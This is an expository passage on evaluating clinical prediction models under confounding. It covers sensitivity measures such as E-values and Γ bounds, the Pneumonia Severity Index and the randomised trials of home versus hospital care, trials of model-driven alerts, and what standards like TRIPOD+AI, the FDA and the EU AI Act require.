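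When a weighted test gives a bad result, it can be hard to tell whether the model or the test is at fault. "A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention" reports good calibration for its final model when the researchers constructed the missing outcomes from the treatment effects already in the model. That check assumes those effects are correct. When they used Keogh and van Geloven's method instead, the model looked miscalibrated. But a few people had enormous weights, and when the researchers estimated the treatment effects under the same assumptions, some were reversed. The records probably lacked some of the reasons for treatment, in which case the weighted result isn't reliable either.

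### Choosing among models

Developers often train many candidate models and keep the one with the best score. Doutreligne and Varoquaux compared scores for this purpose on 1,000 simulated datasets and on three collections that combined real patients' characteristics with simulated effects. Because they knew the true effects, they could check how accurately the model with the best value of each score estimated them.

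The best score on average was the R-risk:

R-risk = average of [ (Y − m(X)) − (D − e(X)) × t(X) ]²

In this formula, m(X) is the average outcome for patients like this one, whatever their treatment, e(X) is their chance of treatment, and t(X) is the effect the candidate model predicts. If patients got a treatment that similar patients usually don't get, their outcomes should differ from the average by an amount that matches the treatment's effect. The R-risk penalises a model when its predicted effect doesn't match that difference.

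In simulations where treated and untreated patients were similar, models chosen by the R-risk had an error in the estimated treatment effect 1% above that of the best candidate, compared with 10% for models chosen by ordinary squared error. Weighting the squared error usually helped little, although the weighted score did slightly better than the R-risk when the treatment effect was very large. Every score became less reliable as the treated and untreated patients differed more.

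The R-risk gives less weight to errors about patients like those with asthma, who nearly all went to intensive care. Doutreligne and Varoquaux show that it weights errors in the effect by e(X) × (1 − e(X)), which is 0.25 if half of a group gets the treatment but only about 0.05 if 95% does. Errors about the second group therefore count about a fifth as much as errors about the first, although these may be the patients a new policy would harm most. Like the other scores, the R-risk can't detect an unmeasured confounder.

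### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

No test can rule out a hidden confounder, so researchers ask how strong one would need to be to change the conclusion. The idea goes back to the debate about smoking and lung cancer, when Cornfield and others argued that a hidden cause could explain the association only if it were very strongly linked to smoking, and that nobody had found such a cause.

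The E-value turns this into a number. *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (2026) gives the formula for a risk ratio RR above 1:

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

An association with a risk ratio of 3.6 has an E-value of 6.66, meaning that a confounder would need risk ratios of at least 6.66 with both the exposure and the outcome to explain the whole association. Weaker confounding can explain a weaker association. *Interpretable Discovery of Heterogeneous Causal Dose-Response Curves* (2026) estimates that death rates in American counties are 8.9% higher at an air pollution level of 9 micrograms per cubic metre than at 5, which gives an E-value of only 1.40.

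When the analysis of the invented hospital leaves out severity, intensive care appears to multiply an asthma patient's risk of death by 1.3, which gives an E-value of 1.9. Severe pneumonia easily exceeds that value in its association with both intensive care and death. It is about seven times as common among asthma patients in intensive care as among those in ordinary care, and it quadruples the risk of death.

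When treatment decisions are repeated, weaker confounding can be enough to undermine a result. *Quantifying Robustness to Unmeasured Confounding in Time-Varying Treatment Confounder Settings* (2026) describes a result that would lose statistical significance if a confounder had risk ratios of 2.41 at one point in time, or just 1.77 at each of two. An E-value is a threshold and doesn't give the probability that a confounder that strong exists. *A Bayesian Reinterpretation of Cornfield-Type Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) makes this point and proposes putting probabilities on the strength of confounding, but someone still has to choose those probabilities.

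Ek and Zachariah (2025), in *Learning Treatment Allocations with Risk Control Under Partial Identifiability*, instead limit how much a hidden factor could influence doctors. Among patients who look the same in the records, it may multiply or divide the odds of treatment by at most Γ (gamma). An estimate then becomes a range. Applying their inequality to the invented asthma patients, with severity recorded, gives these risks of death:

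| Γ | Ordinary care | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no hidden confounding) | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| 1.5 | 18.7% to 34.5% | 11.5% to 14.0% |
| 2 | 15.5% to 44.0% | 11.0% to 15.5% |

The ranges meet at Γ = 2. For larger Γ, this calculation can't rule out that intensive care makes no difference. The calculation is cautious because it assumes the worst case for how the hidden factor affects survival.

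To judge which values of Γ are realistic, researchers leave out a measured variable and see how much the odds change. In this hospital, the odds of intensive care for an asthma patient with severe pneumonia are 9 to 1, but about 1.2 to 1 if severity is left out, a change by a factor of about seven. So an unmeasured variable that influenced doctors much less than severity did could still leave the question open. A doctor who knows the hospital might know whether one exists.

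### Predicting prostate cancer without surgery

A recent application has most of these strengths and weaknesses. In *Predicting disease progression under a “treatment-naive” counterfactual scenario*, Zugna, Destefanis and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model for men with prostate cancer would still work if nobody had their prostate removed. The model, from Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, predicts whether the cancer will spread, using inputs such as age, a blood test result and biopsy findings.

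The researchers used the records of 710 men in Turin, 302 of whom had the operation within six months of diagnosis. Over five years, the cancer spread in 48 men, and 83 died of other causes. They fitted models of both events for each month, then used the g-formula to simulate 7,090 similar men who never had the operation.

They compared a model fitted to the real records with one fitted to the simulated men. On the simulated men, the models had AUCs of 0.83 and 0.84, and both were well calibrated. When they applied both models to the real patients, 11.6% of the patients moved to a different band of predicted risk, about 7% to a higher band and 4.5% to a lower one. Most bands were five percentage points wide.

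The small difference doesn't show that ignoring surgery did little harm here, because the simulated outcomes came from the same fitted g-formula, and testing on them can't reveal a confounder that the g-formula missed. The data also give only an imprecise estimate of how well surgery prevents the cancer from spreading. The estimated rate of spread was 36% lower with surgery, but the uncertainty range ran from 68% lower to 29% higher.

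Men who had surgery died of causes other than prostate cancer at a rate 61% lower than the rest, even after adjustment for age, other illnesses and social deprivation. The surgery is unlikely to prevent that many deaths from other diseases, and Zugna and colleagues think surgeons probably selected healthier men in ways the records don't capture. The simulation still treated the whole difference as an effect of surgery, so more of the simulated men died of other causes and fewer lived long enough for their cancer to spread.

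The 408 men who did not have surgery received a mixture of radiotherapy, hormones, palliative care and monitoring. The model's estimate of the risk "without surgery" is therefore the risk under whatever the Turin doctors did instead. A patient deciding whether to have any treatment at all would need a different prediction.

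## Randomised trials and what standards ask for before deployment

Surgeons in Turin probably chose men who were healthier in ways the records don't capture. If the men had been assigned to surgery at random, the surgeons' impressions could not have influenced the choice, and the two groups would have differed only by chance.

With random assignment, the death rate among people given ordinary care estimates the risk that the whole group would face under ordinary care:

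P(Y = 1 | X, D = 0) = P(Y(0) = 1 | X)

Estimates from observational records need a similar equation, but there it is an assumption about how doctors made decisions. In a trial, random assignment makes the equation true even for causes nobody measured.

A trial could therefore distinguish World A from World C, which have identical records in the theory section. In World A, intensive care saves patients with asthma. In World C, it has no effect, but doctors choose the likely survivors for it. Suppose a hospital in each world randomises 200 asthma patients, half to intensive care and half to ordinary care. In World A, about 25 of the 100 patients in ordinary care die, compared with five of the 100 in intensive care. In World C, about six die in each group.

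Such a trial measures the effect of the treatment, but not the effect of giving doctors a model, which they may ignore, misread or trust too much. To measure the effect of the model, researchers randomise who uses it, usually by clinician or hospital. Randomising individual patients can make the effect harder to detect, because a doctor who has learned from the model's predictions for one patient may then treat patients in the control group differently.

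Randomising whole hospitals has a cost. Patients at the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes, so each extra patient there adds less information than a patient somewhere new. Statisticians divide the number of patients by a design effect:

design effect = 1 + (n − 1) × ρ

Here n is the number of patients per hospital and ρ measures how similar outcomes are among patients at the same hospital. With 100 patients at each of 32 hospitals and a ρ of 0.02, the design effect is 2.98, so the 3,200 patients provide about as much information as 1,070 independent ones.

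The result of such a trial also depends on whether the doctors in it follow the model's recommendations. If a model recommends sending asthma patients home and the doctors always overrule it, the trial will correctly find no harm to those patients, but the same model could kill people at a hospital where doctors defer to it.

### A score built from the Pittsburgh records

Researchers ran both kinds of trial on a scoring rule that grew out of the Pittsburgh project and became known as the Pneumonia Severity Index. Fine, Auble and colleagues (1997) introduced it in *A prediction rule to identify low-risk patients with community-acquired pneumonia*. The rule gives points for age, certain other illnesses and abnormal findings, such as a breathing rate of 30 or more breaths a minute, and sorts patients into five classes by their risk of death within 30 days. Guidelines later recommended home treatment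 for classes I to III and hospital treatment for classes IV and V.

The index came from the same data as the asthma rule. Fine was on the Pittsburgh team, and both projects used 14,199 adult inpatients. An earlier version of the index also drew on 14,199 patients, at 78 hospitals, and 1,542 of them died. Ambrosino and colleagues counted the same number of deaths, with 1,091 in their training set and 451 in their test set.

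Asthma isn't part of the score. The illnesses that add points are cancer, liver disease, heart failure, kidney disease and cerebrovascular disease, which includes stroke. Asthma therefore doesn't lower a patient's estimated risk, as it did with the rule learner, but it doesn't raise it either. A 30-year-old with asthma, none of the listed illnesses and normal vital signs is in class I, the lowest-risk class.

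Leaving out asthma doesn't remove the underlying problem, because the other points still came from deaths under hospital care. In *Examining the Validity of Severity Measures in Today's Health Policy Context*, Iezzoni (1995) raised this objection to the earlier version, whose developers had suggested using it to choose patients for less intensive treatment. Iezzoni argued that recommending this use was premature because the study had not tested it.

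Iezzoni also described a patient with pneumonia and a debilitating chronic illness who wants only comfort care. Doctors don't order the usual blood tests, so no abnormal results appear and the score is low, even though the patient may be dying. The score is misleading because doctors did less than usual, whereas the asthma rule probably arose because they did more.

Fine and colleagues checked the 1997 index on another 38,039 inpatients and on the 2,287 people in the later Pittsburgh, Boston and Halifax study, some of whom had stayed at home. Within each class, death rates were similar in these two groups and the group used to build the index, at 0.1% to 0.4% in class I, 0.6% to 0.7% in class II and 0.9% to 2.8% in class III. In the later study, only seven of the 1,575 patients in these three classes died, four from causes related to pneumonia.

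That is better evidence than another set of inpatients would have given, but doctors had still decided who went home. If they admitted everyone who needed hospital care, the death rate among patients sent home would be low even if sending the admitted patients home would have killed some of them.

### Home or hospital by random assignment

Carratalà and colleagues tested the decision directly by randomising 224 patients in classes II and III at two Barcelona hospitals to treatment at home or in hospital. Everyone received the antibiotic levofloxacin, either as tablets at home or through a drip for about the first two days in hospital. The average hospital stay was five days.

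Varon (2005) summarises the results in *Community-Acquired Pneumonia*. Treatment succeeded for 83.6% of the 110 patients at home and 80.7% of the 114 in hospital. Success meant meeting seven conditions, including recovery from pneumonia, no medical complications, no change of antibiotic and no later admission to hospital. The uncertainty range for the difference ran from 7.1 percentage points worse at home to 12.9 points better.

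The trial excluded patients with respiratory failure, weakened immune systems, complicated fluid around the lungs, social problems that made home care unsafe, or another illness that required admission. Someone having a severe asthma attack would probably not have qualified. The trial also excluded patients in class I, and those in classes IV and V, whom doctors generally agreed should be in hospital.

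The only patient who died was in the home group and had been admitted to hospital with a loss of blood supply to the intestine two weeks after the pneumonia diagnosis. With one death among 110 people, the true death rate at home could be as high as about 5%. The trial was far too small to compare deaths, because researchers would need about 4,600 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2%.

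The trial's registration and funding also call for some caution. Its entry in a public trial register, ISRCTN's *Outpatient care compared with hospitalisation in low-risk patients with community-acquired pneumonia* (2004), dates from almost two years after enrolment ended and doesn't state the main outcome. The drug company Aventis was among the funders. Neither is a specific reason to doubt that results were similar at home and in hospital, but registering the trial before it began would have ruled out a later change to the definition of success.

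*Comparison of outcomes for low-risk outpatients and inpatients with pneumonia* (Labarère, Stone and colleagues, 2007) was a larger study that used statistical adjustment instead of random assignment to compare 944 people treated at home with 549 treated in hospital. All were in classes I to III, with adequate oxygen levels and no recorded medical or social reason that ruled out home treatment. Even so, 2.6% of the hospital patients died within 30 days, compared with 0.1% of those at home.

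Hospital care was unlikely to be the cause, since doctors had probably admitted the sicker patients. Labarère and colleagues used patients' recorded characteristics to estimate each one's chance of being treated at home (the propensity score). They then matched 242 patients treated at home with 242 treated in hospital who had similar scores. In these matched groups, the death rates were 0.4% at home and 0.8% in hospital, a difference of one death. In an adjusted analysis of the whole group, patients treated at home were more likely to have returned to work.

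The percentages imply that 14 of the hospital patients died, only two of whom had a match. The other 12 were among the 307 hospital patients without a match. These unmatched patients matter for judging the index because about 4% of them died, although it had classed them as low risk. The matched comparison can't show what would have happened to them at home. Labarère and colleagues conclude that doctors' judgement is an important complement to the score.

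### Giving the index to hospitals

Those patients came from a trial that randomised hospitals instead of patients. HealthDay reported in December 2005 that a team led by Fine assigned 32 emergency departments in Pennsylvania and Connecticut to low-, moderate- or high-intensity programmes to promote a pneumonia guideline. The guideline used the index and the patient's oxygen level to recommend treatment at home or in hospital. Every department received the guideline, so the trial compared levels of promotion, not care with and without the index.

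*Effect of increasing the intensity of implementing pneumonia guidelines* (Yealy, Auble and colleagues, 2005) compared programmes for putting the guidelines into practice. The low-intensity programme consisted mainly of mailed material and a voluntary improvement plan. The high-intensity one added teaching, reminders and feedback on doctors' decisions. About 62% of low-risk patients went home in the high-intensity group, compared with about 38% in the low-intensity group, and deaths did not differ significantly.

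Even with the strongest programme, doctors often disagreed with the index. Aujesky, McCausland and colleagues (2009) asked them why in *Reasons Why Emergency Department Providers Do Not Rely on the Pneumonia Severity Index*. Doctors in the high-intensity departments admitted 258 of 689 low-risk patients. They gave reasons for 249 of these admissions, most often another illness that they thought made home treatment unsafe. The reason was asthma or chronic obstructive lung disease for 16 patients and wheezing or breathlessness for 23.

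The doctors added information that the score left out. Aujesky and colleagues list asthma attacks among the conditions that critics say the index may not address, and the form that calculated the score included an instruction for doctors to use their own judgement. The trial therefore tested the index together with doctors who could overrule it. A hospital that enforced the recommendation automatically would be using a policy the trial did not test, and would send home some of the patients whom these doctors admitted.

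An earlier trial in Canada has the same limitation, because it tested the index as only one part of a package. Marrie, Lau and colleagues (2000), in *A controlled trial of a critical pathway for treatment of community-acquired pneumonia*, randomised 19 hospitals to usual care or to the index combined with levofloxacin and rules for when patients could leave. Hospitals using the package admitted 31% of low-risk patients, compared with 49% at hospitals providing usual care, with no significant increase in deaths or complications.

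*Increasing outpatient treatment of mild community-acquired pneumonia* (Chalmers, Akram and Hill, 2011) combined six studies of programmes that used a severity score. The odds of home treatment were 2.3 times as high with a programme as without one. The odds of death were 17% lower, but the uncertainty range went from 41% lower to 17% higher. Readmission rates were similar. Chalmers and colleagues considered the programmes safe but noted that all the studies had significant limitations.

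An increase in deaths would be hard to see in these comparisons because most patients receive care in the same place either way. Suppose a programme raises the share of 1,000 low-risk patients treated at home from 40% to 60%. If home treatment doubles the risk of death for the 200 who move, from 1% to 2%, total deaths rise from about 10 to 12. Detecting that difference reliably would take more than 40,000 patients in each group, before allowing for similarities between patients in the same hospital.

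The evidence supports the Pittsburgh team's assumption for adults in classes II and III, who can usually recover from pneumonia at home if they have enough oxygen, can take tablets and have no other reason to be in hospital. For class I, the support comes from observational comparisons and from trials of the index in use. None of these studies shows that a low predicted risk is enough reason to send someone home, and none randomised a group of asthma patients large enough to test the danger the doctors feared.

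### Choosing customers by their risk of leaving

The index helps doctors decide which patients can do without hospital care. Companies often use predictions to decide who should get something extra, such as a discount for customers who seem likely to leave. An experiment can test whether those are the right customers to choose.

Ascarza (2018), in *Retention Futility*, used field experiments at a mobile phone company and a membership organisation. Both had given a retention offer to randomly selected customers, including some at low predicted risk of leaving, so Ascarza could compare customers with and without the offer at every level of risk. The customers most likely to leave were not necessarily the ones the offer persuaded to stay. Choosing customers by their estimated response to the offer would have kept more of them than choosing by risk.

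Suppose 80% of customers in one group will leave without an offer and 78% will leave with one. In another group, the offer lowers the share who leave from 30% to 20%. Making 1,000 offers to the first group keeps 20 customers who would otherwise have left, while making them to the second keeps 100. If a company targets the customers most likely to leave, even an accurate model of who will leave could lead it to send every offer to the first group.

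An offer can also backfire. Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher (2016), in *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations*, analysed an experiment in which a phone company encouraged some customers to switch to plans that suited their usage better. Over the next three months, 10% of the customers who received a recommendation left, compared with 6% of those who did not. The recommendation may have prompted people to reconsider a contract they would otherwise have kept out of habit.

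Risk and benefit sometimes go together. In the invented hospital from the theory section, patients with asthma had both the highest risk under ordinary care and the most to gain from intensive care. But the only way to know whether risk predicts benefit well is to measure the treatment's effect at different levels of risk.

### When clinicians see the prediction

Cooper and colleagues suggested randomising clinicians to see a model's predictions, and researchers later ran such a trial in anaesthesia. In *Impact of Risk Assessments on Prophylactic Antiemetic Prescription and the Incidence of Postoperative Nausea and Vomiting*, Kappen, Moons and colleagues (2014) randomised 79 anaesthetists either to see each patient's predicted risk of nausea after surgery or not to see it. Those who saw the predictions gave more preventive drugs, particularly to patients at high risk, but their patients were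 not significantly less likely to feel sick.

The model changed decisions in the intended direction but did not improve the outcome, so the problem must have arisen after the prediction. For example, the drugs might have been too weak, or their use might have increased too little.

Other trials have had better results. *System for High-Intensity Evaluation During Radiation Therapy* (Hong, Eclov and colleagues, 2020) used a model to find patients likely to need emergency care or admission during radiotherapy. The trial randomised 311 courses of treatment that the model had flagged as high risk to weekly or twice-weekly check-ups. Patients had emergency visits or admissions in 22.3% of the courses with weekly check-ups and 12.3% of those with twice-weekly check-ups.

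This design shows that extra check-ups help the patients the model flagged, but not that the model chose the patients who would benefit most, because nobody randomised low-risk patients to extra check-ups. As with the phone customers, some patients at lower risk might have benefited just as much.

*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports deaths in a trial of a model that read heart tracings and warned doctors about hospital patients at high risk of dying. Among 15,965 patients, 3.6% of those in the alert group died within 90 days, compared with 4.3% in the control group. The reduction was larger among patients the model classed as high risk, where an effect of the alerts should appear.

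An accurate alert can also fail to help. Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, studied a simple rule that detected kidney injury from blood tests, so there was little doubt that the flagged patients had it. Of about 6,000 patients at six hospitals, 21.3% got worse, needed dialysis or died when doctors received an alert, compared with 20.9% when they didn't. At the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 8.6% in the other group.

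The higher death rate could be due to chance, since it comes from a small part of the trial. But without random assignment, researchers might have blamed it on sicker patients, or never noticed it. The trial is also a reason to test alerts at several kinds of hospital, since staff at each may respond differently to the same message.

### What developers have to state

Few developers have to run such trials before a hospital can use their model. Some standards cover what developers publish and others cover what they may sell. A reader could better judge whether a model like the asthma rule is dangerous by knowing what treatment patients in the data received, which decision the model will change, and what evidence there is about how that change affects patients.

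| Standard | Past treatment | Decision to be changed | Outcomes beyond accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | Yes, where relevant | Intended purpose and place in care | Not required |
| PROBAST+AI | No separate domain | Considered when judging applicability | Not required |
| US device rules | No general requirement | Intended use | Depends on the device |
| EU device rules | No general requirement | Intended purpose | Clinical benefit, often without a trial |
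| EU AI Act | No explicit requirement | Intended purpose | No general trial requirement |

TRIPOD+AI (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a 27-item checklist for reporting studies of prediction models, comes closest to covering past treatment. Researchers should describe any treatments patients received and how these were handled in the analysis, if relevant. They should also explain the model's purpose, its users and its place in patients' care.

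"If relevant" leaves much to the developer's judgement. The Pittsburgh team's 46 variables included no treatments, so they could have met this item only by stating that the information was missing. Readers would still have learned something useful, that nobody could check why asthma looked safe. The checklist also doesn't require developers to say which patients would lose treatment if doctors followed the model.

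PROBAST+AI, which Moons, Damen and colleagues published in 2025, helps reviewers judge the quality of a model and the risk of bias in its evaluation. Its questions cover participants and data sources, predictors, outcomes and analysis. A good rating means the study probably measured the model's performance fairly, but it doesn't mean the model is safe to use for deciding which patients to send home.

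The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires manufacturers to state what a medical device is for. It allows most AI devices onto the market because they are substantially equivalent to an existing device, a route that often doesn't require a new trial of patients' outcomes. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe the data behind an AI device, how the device fits into clinical work and how well it performs in different groups of patients.

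American law exempts some decision-support software from these rules if clinicians can review the basis of its recommendations for themselves. In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance to apply lighter oversight to more of this software. The exemption relies on clinicians to notice mistakes, but they can easily miss a confounded effect that points in the direction they expect.

European device rules formally require more. Manufacturers must carry out a clinical evaluation covering safety, performance and clinical benefit, which can mean better patient outcomes or better management of care. Official guidance for software divides the evidence into three parts: a valid link between the output and the patient's condition, technical performance, and clinical performance. Developers can often provide this evidence from existing records, so a model may meet these requirements without a randomised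 trial.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties for high-risk systems, including many medical devices. Developers must document where their data came from and what they assume the data represent, look for biases, and design the system so that people can oversee it. If a system keeps learning after its release, developers must limit the risk that biased outputs feed into later training. This requirement covers part of the retraining problem at the invented cancer centre, but the Act doesn't specifically require developers to identify who received treatment in the original data.

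Those duties don't yet apply to AI in medical devices. The Act originally set them to start in August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay of up to a year. Developers could meet many of the duties by keeping thorough records of how they built and tested a model. Such records could show that the treatment data are missing, but they couldn't supply the missing outcomes.

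### Treating the model as an intervention

Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues (2025), in *AI as an intervention*, argue that developers should start from the outcome they want to improve and work backwards. Because a model can improve health only by changing what someone does, they want developers to estimate the effect of that change. On this view, a hospital should evaluate a model much as it would a new treatment, with accuracy as an early check. In 1997, Cooper and colleagues similarly called for careful validation of their predictions, preferably through randomised trials.

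The usual objection to randomised trials is that they are slow and expensive, and that the model will have changed before the results arrive. The pneumonia index illustrates the delay. The patients in the original data left hospital in 1987 and 1988, the index appeared in 1997, and the Barcelona trial enrolled its last patient in 2002 and published its results in 2005. Unlike the index, Epic's second sepsis model can be retrained at each hospital, so a trial of one version may provide little evidence about the version used elsewhere.

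But not every new version of a model needs its own trial. The Barcelona trial tested the decision to treat certain patients at home, and its result remains useful if a new model selects the same kinds of patients. The result would not cover a version that also sent home people with low oxygen levels. The FDA already lets manufacturers agree on certain future changes with it in advance, and this process could separate routine updates from changes that need new evidence about patients.

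A hospital can spend less on recruitment and follow-up by running a trial through its computer system. The system can randomise which clinicians see a model's score and collect the outcomes from routine records. This doesn't reduce the number of patients needed to detect a rare harm, and finding deaths after discharge would still require follow-up outside the hospital.

Continuing to randomise treatment for a few patients could keep later versions of a model from learning only from decisions shaped by earlier ones. Suppose the invented cancer centre had given radiotherapy to a random 10% of patients with fast-growing tumours instead of stopping it for all of them. After 1,000 such patients, about 50% of the 100 who had radiotherapy would have survived for six months, compared with about 20% of the other 900. A retrained model could learn both survival rates. The centre would have had strong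 evidence that withholding radiotherapy was harmful long before it had treated all 1,000 patients.

Randomising patients is ethical only while doctors are unsure which care is better. The Pittsburgh doctors had no such doubt about patients with asthma and would have refused to send them home at random. A trial without those patients could not have shown whether the model was safe for them.
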